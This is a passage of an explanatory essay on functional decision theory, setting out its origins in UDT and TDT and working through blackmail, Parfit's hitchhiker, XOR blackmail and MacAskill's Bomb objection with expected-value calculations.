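FDT grew out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky started in 2009. He had been referring there to an unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT). Wei Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon and posted an alternative, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. Dai imagines an agent who knows her own program and asks what would follow if it returned one output rather than another on her present input. Any other program that always gives the same output as hers would also return the new one, which would have further consequences. Dai's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent evaluates her options without first updating on what she has observed.

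Yudkowsky responded within a week with a summary of his own theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Its central idea, that an agent should choose as though she controlled the output of an abstract computation, is very close to Dai's. According to riceissa's *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)* (2019), the difference is that a TDT agent conditions on her observations and a UDT agent does not. If that is right, TDT has the combination in the third row of the table above, although MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier theory that did.

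Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of UDT and a successor to TDT. It shares TDT's use of graphs and UDT's treatment of observations. Dai does not endorse the graphs. He would have the agent condition on the statement "my program outputs *a*", much as an EDT agent conditions on her act. The agent would use probabilities for mathematical statements that she hasn't yet worked out. In the comments on riceissa's comparison, Dai calls this simpler and more elegant, and says he knows of no compelling argument for the graphs. Another commenter quotes an email in which Soares gives this disagreement as one reason why FDT has its own name. It's unclear how much the disagreement matters in practice, since riceissa knew of no problem on which Dai's original theory and the FDT formula above give different answers.

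### Choosing an act or a whole policy

The formula above selects one action for one observation. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version in which the agent selects a policy, π, for all observations at once:

π\* = argmax over π of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲) = π))

The agent then looks up her observation *x* in the best policy and does π\*(*x*). Yudkowsky and Soares leave this version aside for simplicity, because they think it makes a difference only in some problems with several agents. With transparent boxes, for example, an agent who chose her outputs for "full" and "empty" separately would arrive at the same policy as one who compared all four policies. That policy is to one-box on "full" and two-box on "empty", which is worth $990,010. The others are worth $990,000, $11,000 and $10,010.

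Choosing an output separately for each observation can go wrong when the best output for one depends on the output for another. Dai noticed this problem in his original theory and replaced it in 2010 with a version that selects policies. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with a coin toss. Someone shows the agent how the coin landed and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have said had it landed the other way, and pays her nothing if the two answers differ. Let *r* be the probability she assigns to saying "$20" on seeing the other side. Saying "$20" is worth $20*r*, and saying "$10" is worth $10 × (1 − *r*). If *r* is less than one third, she says "$10" whichever side she sees, so her low expectation proves correct and she keeps missing the extra $10. An agent who compares policies chooses to say "$20" on either side, because that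 policy is worth $20.

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) gives an example with many agents. A thousand agents share the same deterministic decision process, cannot communicate, and care only about their own payoffs. Each may pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000, and volunteers get nothing. When the agents all observe the same thing, they all make the same choice. Either everyone loses $1 or everyone gets nothing, so nobody volunteers.

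Suppose now that each agent also sees her own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. But a policy can now assign different acts to different numbers, and the best policies have exactly one volunteer. Before an agent learns her number, such a policy is worth:

0.999 × $1,000,000 − 0.001 × $1 ≈ $999,000

That is better than the agents could do by volunteering at random. The best probability for each agent to volunteer would be about 0.7%, which would give an average payoff of about $992,000.

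The outcome is less clear when FDT agents choose act by act. The post's author is unsure, but believes that nobody would volunteer, since agents who see different numbers run the function on different inputs and so choose independently. That is correct if each agent counts only what happens to the holder of her own number. But in the transparent-box calculation, the agent does not condition on what she has seen. If agent 17 likewise averages over all the numbers she might have had, and expects no agent with another number to volunteer, then volunteering on "17" is worth about $999,000 and abstaining is worth nothing, so she volunteers. The other 999 can reason in the same way, and if they all do, everyone pays $1 and nobody gets anything. If she instead expects agent 18 to volunteer, volunteering herself would lower her average by about $1,000, so she abstains. As with the coin, her choice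 depends on what she already expects her function to do with other observations.

Comparing policies avoids this, but leaves a tie to break. A thousand policies have exactly one volunteer, and they are all equally good. The FDT paper doesn't specify how to choose among them. Agents with identical decision processes will break the tie identically and agree on who volunteers. An agent who already knew her number would not want to adopt FDT if the tie-break made her the volunteer. A commenter also doubts that a good decision theory should have to choose between tied options when it could leave the choice to a coin flip. But if each agent independently picked a number at random and volunteered only if it was her own, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody volunteered.

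## Predictors that decide whether to act

The volunteers had to plan for a thousand different observations. A threat is simpler, because the threatener predicts only what her target would do if he received it. He only has to choose his output for that one observation, so comparing acts and comparing policies give the same answer. Working out which facts depend on that output is harder.

### Mechanical blackmail

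Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. If she runs the program, the victim receives a letter saying that he can stop it only by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop it herself, so she runs it only if she is quite sure that he would pay. Since she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $1,000,000 if he refuses, running it is worthwhile only if the probability that he pays is above about 99.9%.

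The program removes a causal reason that a victim might otherwise have to refuse. An ordinary blackmailer may decide not to publish after a refusal, since publishing would hurt her too, but the program will publish regardless. Once the letter has come, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents both pay.

An FDT agent who holds the letter sets his output for "letter" and follows the arrows from there. The blackmailer's forecast depends on that output, except when she makes a mistake. Her forecast determines whether she runs the program. That determines whether he sees a letter, and so whether he acts on his output for "letter" or the one for "no letter". His loss depends on whether the program runs and whether he pays. He holds everything else fixed, including the secret, the size of the demand and the blackmailer's skill at forecasting.

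In terms of her hit rate *h* against men who would pay and her false-alarm rate *e* against men who would refuse, the average losses are:

Paying: *h* × demand

Refusing: *e* × damage

So FDT tells him to refuse when

*e* × damage < *h* × demand

The captive's condition for standing still in front of the emperor's bear, *e* < 0.75*h*, is the same rule. Her death counts as a damage of 1, and running counts as a demand of 0.75 because it leaves her a 75% chance of dying.

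If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, a man who would pay loses $1,000 and a man who would refuse loses nothing. Commenters on *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* found this version hard to make sense of, because a man who would refuse can never receive the letter. One argued that asking what the victim should do is a mistake, since he can only discover what kind of agent he is. Another argued that if a man who is certain to refuse gets a letter anyway, the blackmailer's decision never depended on his.

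Small errors remove both difficulties. When *h* is 1, FDT refuses as long as *e* is below $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.1%. For Yudkowsky and Soares's fallible blackmailer, *e* is 0.09%. Refusing her costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses.

Of 10,000 men who would refuse to pay, nine get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, a total of $9 million. All 10,000 men who would pay get a letter and lose $1,000 each, a total of $10 million. A refuser who gets a letter and knows that he will refuse also knows that the blackmailer misjudged him and that paying $1,000 would save him $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that he should still refuse, because agents who decide this way lose less on average.

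Their paper also says that the FDT agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. That appears to be a misprint, because a lower error rate makes refusing cheaper. Refusing would cost only $110 at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%, where paying would be better.

Before the forecast, even a CDT or EDT agent would buy a device that forced him to refuse. By the calculations above, the device would be worth up to $1,000 against the perfect blackmailer and up to $100 against the one who errs 0.09% of the time.

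The threshold depends heavily on how large the demand is compared with the damage. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a blackmailer demands $1 to keep secrets whose release would do about $1,000,000 of harm, so FDT refuses only if *e* is below one in a million. The blackmailer errs once in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), which is far below that threshold, so FDT refuses.

### A forecast made from an old copy

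Mechanical blackmail adapts a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015). In the original, a researcher obtains the source code of an AI program that has grown rich on the stock market. He threatens to release a virus that will crash the market unless the program wires him $100 million within a day. If he releases it, he and the program will each lose at least $150 million. If the losses are exactly $150 million, he is demanding two thirds of the damage, so FDT refuses as long as *e* is below two thirds of *h*. This condition is much easier to meet than the one in Mechanical blackmail.

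Soares and Fallenstein attribute the program's trouble to how it treats its observation. If it takes the released virus as given and chooses the best act, it pays. If it compares policies from the standpoint before the forecast, it finds that refusing is better and refuses. As with the transparent boxes, a causal theorist can accept this remedy, because the researcher read the program's policy in its code before making his forecast.

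They then change the timing to show where the causal remedy fails. In "retro blackmail", the researcher gets a copy of the program's *original* code. Then, before he decides whether to release the virus, the program has a chance to rewrite itself so that it can never pay. The researcher knows this and has to predict from the original code whether the program will take that chance.

According to CDT, the program should not rewrite itself, because nothing it does now can physically affect the researcher's copy. If the researcher predicts from the copy that the program will rewrite itself, he will make no threat, and rewriting gains nothing. If he predicts that it won't, he will make the threat whether or not it does, and a program that has made itself unable to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent could be willing to spend $49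 million to avoid being rewritten.

FDT gives the opposite answer because the original code and the running program compute the same function. If that function outputs "rewrite", the researcher, who studied the original code, will expect a rewrite and will not release the virus. An agent can therefore evaluate policies by their physical effects alone when the predictor examines it after the policy is in place, but when the predictor works from an earlier copy, the agent also has to consider what depends logically on its function.

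### Parfit's hitchhiker

Under FDT, an agent should sometimes pay money that a predictor expected from him. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's case, a driver offers to take a dying man to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For him, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

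A CDT agent who has reached the city is already safe and gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent also takes his arrival as given and would rather learn that he had kept the $1,000. Neither would pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

The FDT agent sets his output for "I am in the city". Whether he can promise honestly depends on that output. What the driver sees in his face depends on whether he is being honest, and whether he ever reaches the city depends on what she sees. The distance to the city and the driver's skill do not depend on his output. If her 99% applies equally to people who would pay and people who would not, the average losses are:

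Paying: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Not paying: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

He pays, and he would pay even if she were a much worse judge of character, because paying is the better policy as long as she is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

The driver and the blackmailer each want $1,000 from a man who stands to lose $1,000,000, and they act only if they expect him to pay. Being disposed to pay makes either of them more likely to act. FDT therefore recommends that the hitchhiker pay, since he wants the driver to act, and that the blackmail victim refuse, since he does not want the blackmailer to act. CDT and EDT recommend the reverse in both cases, based only on which option is cheaper once the predictor has acted.

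Yudkowsky and Soares call the hitchhiker's choice precisely equivalent to choosing whether to take one or both of two full transparent boxes, and the average payoffs support this. Subtracting $1,000 from every outcome with the boxes lowers the average for one-boxing from $990,010 to $989,010 and the average for two-boxing from $11,000 to $10,000. The hitchhiker's averages are the same if we count survival as a gain of $1,000,000 instead of counting death as a loss.

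Yet many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with the boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people focus on the money left behind in the story of the boxes and on dying in the story of the desert. They also note that a hitchhiker who does not pay the driver betrays someone who saved his life. That is a reason to be wary of using the hitchhiker as evidence for FDT, because a causal decision theorist can agree that he ought to pay but explain it by gratitude or the duty to keep a promise. Neither applies to the choice between boxes.

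The case also depends on how well the hitchhiker knows himself, because the driver detects lies rather than seeing the future. Suppose a man sincerely believes that he will pay but would change his mind at the cash machine. His promise is not a lie, so she would probably give him the ride, and he would keep his $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this by assuming that the agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arriving. Without that assumption, the driver's judgment would depend on what he believes he will do rather than on what he would actually do.

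### XOR blackmail

Some predictors send messages that depend on the agent's policy, although the harm mentioned in the messages does not. In XOR blackmail, which also comes from Soares and Fallenstein, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites. The damage would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, known for his honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter from him. In the letter, he asks for $1,000 and states that he has sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. (XOR means "exclusive or": one or the other but not both.) If he never makes a mistake, there are four possibilities.

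| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent who has received the letter knows that it is true. Given that she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas given that she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays.

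The tickle defence, which helped evidentialists with the smoking lesion, does not help here. Even if the homeowner knows everything about her own inclinations, paying is still evidence of a sound house because the letter is true. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an EDT agent will pay unless she gives paying a probability of zero, in which case she can't evaluate paying.

For an FDT agent, whether the letter arrives depends on her output but the termites do not. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter comes. Her average losses are:

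Paying: *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000

Refusing: *t* × $1,000,000

Being someone who pays raises her average loss by (1 − *t*) × $1,000, the demand multiplied by the chance that she has no termites, and gains her nothing. If *t* is 10%, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000.

Soares and Fallenstein's original version has larger sums. A stock-trading program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender of the letter asks for $100 million. An EDT agent loses $100.2 million on average, because it nearly always pays the $100 million over a scandal that did not happen. An agent that refuses to pay loses $0.6 million on average.

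A CDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. She takes the letter as given and reasons that paying would cost her $1,000 without removing any termites. Suppose a CDT agent and an FDT agent have each received the letter, refused to pay and found termites. Asked what would have happened had she paid, the CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000. The letter would have been false in that case, although the predictor never errs. The FDT agent answers that no letter would have come. Both agree that the house would still have had termites.

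Soares and Levinstein blur this difference. Their FDT agent reasons that she will lose $1,001,000 if she has termites and pays, which is the CDT agent's figure. According to FDT's own hypotheticals, a predictor who expected her to pay would not have written to her about a house with termites, so she would lose only $1,000,000. Paying and refusing therefore tie if she has termites, and paying is worse if she doesn't. FDT still recommends refusing, but paying costs her (1 − *t*) × $1,000 on average rather than a flat $1,000.

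In his LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the predictor neither causes the termites nor threatens to. He points out that for someone who refuses to pay, the letter is a free and valuable warning. An EDT agent never gets this warning, because she receives the letter only when her house has no termites.

No error rate would make paying worthwhile, because the harm does not depend on the policy. A less reliable predictor would send some letters to the wrong people, but paying would still cost $1,000 each time and prevent no damage. In mechanical blackmail, paying does stop the program, and FDT's recommendation depends on how often the program runs against people who refuse.

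### Threats that come regardless

The refusal rule can be turned round to give the largest demand that an FDT agent will meet:

(*e*/*h*) × damage

For damage of $1,000,000 and a blackmailer who always threatens people who would pay, this gives the following limits.

| Chance that she threatens someone who would refuse (*e*) | Largest demand an FDT agent will pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $900 |
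| 10% | $100,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 |

The blackmailer who errs 0.09% of the time could therefore collect $800 from an FDT agent, though not $1,000.

The bottom row describes someone who threatens everybody. Refusing does not make her threats any less likely, so *h* and *e* are equal and drop out of the comparison. FDT does not always recommend refusing, and here an FDT agent pays whenever the demand is smaller than the damage, as a CDT agent would. The same holds if she picks her targets by tossing a coin, since *h* and *e* are then both 0.5. Similarly, a river floods houses whether or not their owners would buy sandbags, so an FDT agent buys sandbags if they cost less than the flood damage.

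Threatening everybody is expensive when carrying out the threat also harms the blackmailer. The lazy blackmailer writes to everyone because 99 people in 100 would pay. If each refusal cost her $1,000,000, as in mechanical blackmail, she would gain $990 and lose $10,000 per letter on average. She profits only if carrying out a threat costs her little or brings her some other benefit.

The blog post *Blackmail, continued* describes one such benefit, using a prosecutor who punishes people for resisting his threats, to frighten others into giving in. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, he would gain nothing by making an example of a UDT agent, because other people would know that her fate had no bearing on theirs. Real people are not perfectly rational and cannot read minds, so he threatens UDT agents as well. The post concludes that even a perfect UDT agent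 must sometimes give in to blackmail. A threatener may also fix her policy in advance so that it does not depend on her target's, a possibility that *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* warns against dismissing.

A victim will rarely know which kind of threatener he faces, and even a slight doubt can change FDT's advice. Suppose that before any letter comes, he is 99% sure that the mechanical blackmailer is a perfect predictor, but thinks there is a 1% chance that she runs her program against everybody. His overall *e* is then 1%. Refusing costs $10,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT tells him to pay. It would tell him to refuse only if he were more than 99.9% sure that she chooses her victims by how they would respond.

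## The objection from what the agent has already seen

Suppose the victim is sure that his blackmailer chooses people by how they would respond. FDT then tells him to refuse with the letter in his hand. Most academic decision theorists reject that advice, and their reason has little to do with how well she predicts. It is that he already has the letter. Their argument has four premises:

1. He knows that she has made the threat.
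2. Nothing he can do now would undo it.
3. A rational choice compares only outcomes that are consistent with what the agent knows.
4. Among those, the agent should choose whichever act has the better outcome.

Paying costs him far less than refusing, so he should pay.

Schwarz makes the point with a man who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. According to FDT, one reason to refuse is that a man who would refuse would probably not have been threatened. Schwarz asks how that is relevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." To block easy replies, he stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, so a man who follows FDT might be in this position. The man is also certain that he will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not deter anybody.

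An FDT agent agrees that he has received a threatening letter and that nothing he does can cause it not to have come. He still compares outcomes in which it came with outcomes in which it didn't. CDT and EDT, by contrast, consider only outcomes consistent with what the agent knows. The objection therefore has wider support than two-boxing does, since a one-boxer who follows EDT will side with the critics.

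Even critics have to limit the restriction, though. If the traveller whose crystal ball has shown her a broken leg compares only outcomes in which she has one, she will ignore the danger of the mountain road, although the road may be what breaks her leg. A critic who finds this absurd will want to hold fixed only what the agent knows *and* cannot affect. The blackmail letter meets that condition if "affect" means "cause", but FDT's defenders deny that causing is the only kind of dependence that matters. So a critic who limits the restriction in this way is not relying on evidence alone.

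### Bomb

The best-known case against FDT is Bomb, from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but she has to pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, predicted her choice by running a simulation of her. If the predictor forecast Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she forecast Left, she put nothing there. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) forecasts. She left a note explaining that she had forecast Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again.

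CDT and EDT agents take Right and lose $100. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent takes Left. If her decision function output "Left", it would also have output "Left" in the simulation, so the box would be empty and she would save $100.

MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must satisfy *Guaranteed Payoffs*. According to this principle, if an agent is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most, because she has no probabilities left to weigh. FDT violates the principle by telling the agent to take Left even though she knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100. One might object that a careful reasoner is never fully certain of anything she observes. MacAskill answers that anything in an agent's evidence has a probability of 1 for her, and that he could restate the principle for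 someone who is only nearly certain.

Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids leaving the visible $1,000 behind in the transparent-box problem. Several commenters on the critique noted that the principle also forbids paying in Parfit's hitchhiker. Bomb is therefore the same kind of case, but it is more disturbing because the agent accepts a huge loss to save very little.

The calculation is the one for mechanical blackmail, with the $100 fee as the demand and her death as the damage. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as this death. We assume for now that the predictor forecasts how she would respond to seeing the bomb, and is equally reliable about people who would take either box. Then *h* is 1 − 10⁻²⁴, *e* is 10⁻²⁴, and the average losses are:

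Taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *D*

Taking Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100 ≈ $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, written by a defender of FDT, gives this threshold as $100 trillion trillion. For someone who values her life at $10 million, the policy costs 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average.

| Average loss | Take Left | Take Right |
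|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | *D* ÷ 10²⁴ | About $100 |
| With the bomb in view | *D* | $100 |

As with the emperor's bear, both rows are correct, but the difference between them is much larger here. A captive who stands still gives up a 25% chance of survival, while the agent in Bomb gives up a happy life it was certain to have. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation in this case much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

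### What the story leaves open

FDT recommends Left only if the forecast depended on what the agent would do on *seeing a bomb*. MacAskill doesn't specify what the agent in the predictor's simulation saw. A commenter on the critique distinguished two possibilities. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, FDT recommends Left. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken it, so a bomb in the real box must be the result of a mistake. In that case the real agent's response to bombs had no influence on the forecast, and FDT agrees with MacAskill that she should take Right. The same is true if the simulated agent could not see into the boxes.

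The note raises a similar problem. To simulate the agent faithfully, the predictor has to show the simulation whatever the real agent will see, including the note, so she must write the note before she knows what the simulation will do. If the real agent will read the same note whatever the simulation does, the agent can't learn from it whether there is a bomb. An agent who would take Left after reading it would almost always find the box empty.

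The predictor can avoid this by simulating an agent who sees both a bomb and a note. If the simulated agent takes Right, the predictor leaves both for the real agent. Otherwise, she leaves neither. The note is then accurate whenever the real agent reads it.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) makes the repair explicit in Bomb\*, a version of the story rewritten partly because of a comment by Stuart Armstrong. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. There is no note, and if she takes Right she has to spend a few hours cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100. FDT still recommends Left, so the objection does not depend on the gaps in the original.

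The error rate needs to be interpreted as carefully as the emperor's 99%. Like the lazy blackmailer who writes to everyone, a predictor might put a bomb in everybody's Left box. That predictor could have a perfect record without sparing anyone who would take Left, and FDT would then recommend Right.

As with blackmail, a slight doubt about this is enough to change FDT's advice. If the agent values her life at $10 million, FDT recommends Left only if, before she saw anything, she thought there was less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the predictor plants bombs for everyone. Hardly any real person could be so confident. The original discussion of Bomb\* likewise says that anyone who met this situation in real life should wonder whether she had gone crazy. But a thought experiment can stipulate what the agent believes, and with the beliefs MacAskill stipulates, the FDT agent takes Left.

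### Whether she knows that the bomb is there

Some defenders deny that the agent knows she is facing a real bomb. If the predictor simulated her in front of one, the simulated agent would also have believed she was real. An agent who would take Left should then think she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent hardly ever sees a bomb. In the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the Left box empty for the real agent.

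Bentham's Bulldog has two answers. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case an agent who is conscious knows that she isn't the simulation. Decision theory also generally assumes that agents are self-interested, and a self-interested simulation would not care what happened to the real agent. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because a simulation that reproduced her reasoning would also conclude that it was conscious, and the predictor would still record its choice.

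The second answer has a bigger problem, which the commenter who asked what the simulation saw had already raised. A selfish agent can reason that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation. Another commenter replied that before opening her eyes, even a selfish agent would want to commit to Left. The first commenter answered that she had made no such commitment, and was not sure how anyone could show that taking Right would be a mistake.

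FDT's recommendation doesn't depend on the woman looking at the bomb having any doubt about who she is. The predictor might have worked with notes on scratch paper, which she couldn't mistake for herself. FDT would still recommend Left as long as those notes tracked her decision function.

A participant in the comments on Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) went further and denied that the described situation has to be real. A policy includes responses to observations that nobody will ever make, and a predictor can still work out those responses. When someone asks what you would do if the sky turned green, the "you" in the question sees a green sky, but it doesn't follow that there is one. Another participant found this incoherent, because anything happening to her is real by definition. The first participant is right if the predictor is perfect, but the predictor in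 this case can make mistakes, and the critics are asking what someone who faces a real bomb should do.

### Dominance

Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss Bomb, but a defender of FDT could try to use their reply to the dominance argument for two-boxing against Guaranteed Payoffs too. They reply that every theory has its own version of dominance. CDT's version holds fixed everything except the act's effects, while FDT's holds fixed the dependence between the agent's output and whatever tracks it. They also construct an evidential version, in which not smoking "dominates" smoking in the lesion case because not smoking is better news. They therefore prefer to compare how much utility the theories achieve in practice.

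This reply doesn't fit Bomb very well, because neither box dominates the other in CDT's sense or FDT's until she looks inside.

| | Take Left | Take Right |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT's comparison** | | |
| Bomb in Left | Death | Lose $100 |
| Left empty | Lose nothing | Lose $100 |
| **FDT's comparison** | | |
| Predictor is right about her | Lose nothing | Lose $100 |
| Predictor is wrong about her | Death | Lose nothing |

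(In the bottom row, someone who would take Right on seeing a bomb loses nothing because the predictor has mistakenly left the box empty, and she can take it for free.)

In each comparison, Left is better in one row and Right in the other. A CDT agent crosses out "Left empty" because she can see the bomb in Left, and she decides from the row that remains. An FDT agent keeps both of her rows and weighs them by their probabilities. The two theories disagree about whether seeing the bomb allows the agent to cross out a row, and EDT agrees with CDT that it does. One commenter suggested that applying Guaranteed Payoffs is little more than judging FDT by CDT's standards. EDT's agreement with CDT counts against that suggestion, although it doesn't make the principle neutral.

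Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, raised a different objection to Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who was certain of everything would also be certain which box she was about to take, so she would have no options left to compare. The principle therefore has to let her act vary while everything else she knows stays fixed. A defender of FDT can ask why the forecast of that act should not vary with it. The critic answers that her act does not cause the forecast, but this brings back the dispute about causes that the appeal to certainty seemed to avoid.

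### The price of a policy

Many defenders accept that the agent burns to death, but think her policy is good despite this. Heighn points out that agents who take Left almost never face the bomb, and keep both their lives and their $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Heighn quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares the critics to people who look at a plane crash and call the passengers morons for boarding. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then says it was irrational to take it. Demski also proposes, as a general rule, that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge the agents by how well they do across everything that procedure could lead to.

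Both comparisons leave out the fact that the agent in Bomb knows about the bomb before choosing. The passengers boarded before they knew that the plane would crash, and the gambler bet before he knew the result. A passenger who learns at the gate that her plane will crash should go home, even if buying the ticket was sensible.

Vaniver has another example that doesn't have this weakness. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. The loser can back out after the toss. The predictor will pay up only if she forecasts that the agent would have paid up after losing. An agent who would pay makes an average profit:

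0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50

Suppose an agent calls heads and the coin lands tails. She is now certain of the state of the world and of what each act would cost her, so by Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out. But if she predictably follows that principle, she can never profit from such a bet. As in Bomb, she decides after learning the bad news, but here the news is bad half the time.

A critic can still reply that it is good to be someone who pays, but irrational to pay. Vaniver admits that defenders have to justify counting everything connected with an act rather than only its effects, and has not found their case as compelling as it should be. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* suggests that defenders need not call Left rational. The agent could instead regard taking it as keeping a commitment that she was wise to make.

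MacAskill objects to judging choices by what the agent believed at the start. Suppose she once thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argues that, by her original beliefs, she should choose avocado. Demski replies that, even by those beliefs, the best policy was always to eat whichever she turned out to prefer. Demski is right because nobody has acted on a prediction of her choice. An FDT agent takes an umbrella when the pavement is wet for the same reason.

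Bentham's Bulldog describes a case that the defence from rarity cannot deal with. A predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep. She then simulates each person to find out whether, thirty years after waking, they would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. She is 99.9% accurate, and wakes only those who she thinks would do it. If waking up is worth *W* to someone and keeping the leg is worth *L*, the averages are:

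Cutting it off: 0.999 × (*W* − *L*)

Keeping it: 0.001 × *W*

FDT recommends cutting it off if *L* is less than about 99.9% of *W*. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because someone who is already awake cannot make it more likely that she is awake.

In Bomb, an agent who follows FDT suffers only if the predictor makes a mistake. Here, of every 1,000 people who would cut off a leg, 999 wake up, and all 999 later lose one. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000. An FDT agent has to say that thirty years awake followed by a life with one leg is better than never waking, and that her output determines which she gets. A critic who relies on Guaranteed Payoffs has to say that the hitchhiker should not pay either, unless gratitude or his promise gives him a reason to.

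### Bomb as extortion

In 2026, a defender of FDT compared Bomb to a ransomware attack. An extortionist encrypts a company's data, and the company can either pay $100 to recover it or refuse and suffer a large loss. A refusal also hurts the extortionist, for example by wasting his hack and drawing the attention of the police, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. The encrypted data corresponds to the bomb, paying to Right and refusing to Left. The analogy adds only a reason for the predictor to spare those who would take Left. A company that would refuse is almost always safe. If the extortionist wrongly expects such a company to pay, it loses its data, but the defender argues that good strategies in games often lose in one situation to gain in others.

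The predictor's motive makes no difference to FDT's calculation, which uses only *h*, *e* and the two losses, but it probably affects our intuitions. People who admire a company for refusing to pay a ransom may be thinking of the attackers it will deter, or of the other victims whose attackers it declines to fund. MacAskill excludes such reasons by making the agent the last person in the universe, and Schwarz excludes deterrence by stipulating that nothing similar will happen to his victim again. If we exclude both reasons for the company too, it is in the same position as the man in Schwarz's example who can avoid ruin by paying $1, and Schwarz thinks that man would be insane to refuse.

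The comparison therefore gives a critic no independent reason to accept Left. It does show that someone who thinks a blackmail victim should refuse purely because of how the blackmailer selected him has no good reason to take Right in Bomb, provided the losses and error rates favour refusing in both cases.

### The complaint that the case is nearly impossible

Another common complaint is that, on the story's numbers, an agent who would take Left will almost never see the bomb. One reader compared Bomb to asking whether you should buy a lottery ticket that, unbeknownst to you, is going to win. Its winning doesn't show that buying it was wise. But if you knew the ticket would win, you should buy it, and the agent in Bomb does know about the bomb. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the choice is crazy and writes that "the fact that this case is rare doesn't matter!"

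The case doesn't have to be so rare. For someone who values her life at $10 million, taking Left is the better policy whenever the error rate is below about 1 in 100,000. Suppose it is one in a million. Of 10 million agents who would take Left, ten burn to death, which is as bad as losing $100 million. Ten million agents who would take Right lose almost $1 billion between them. FDT still recommends Left, but critics can now point to ten people who die by following it.

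A better complaint concerns the stakes. One commenter on the critique imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning you to death. The commenter expects that most people would not touch it, and blames a bias in how we think about tiny chances of terrible outcomes. The same bias could make Left seem worse than it is. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and, if we like, making mistakes more common. With a 5% error rate, the average losses are:

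Taking Left: 0.05 × $1,000 = $50

Taking Right: 0.95 × $100 = $95

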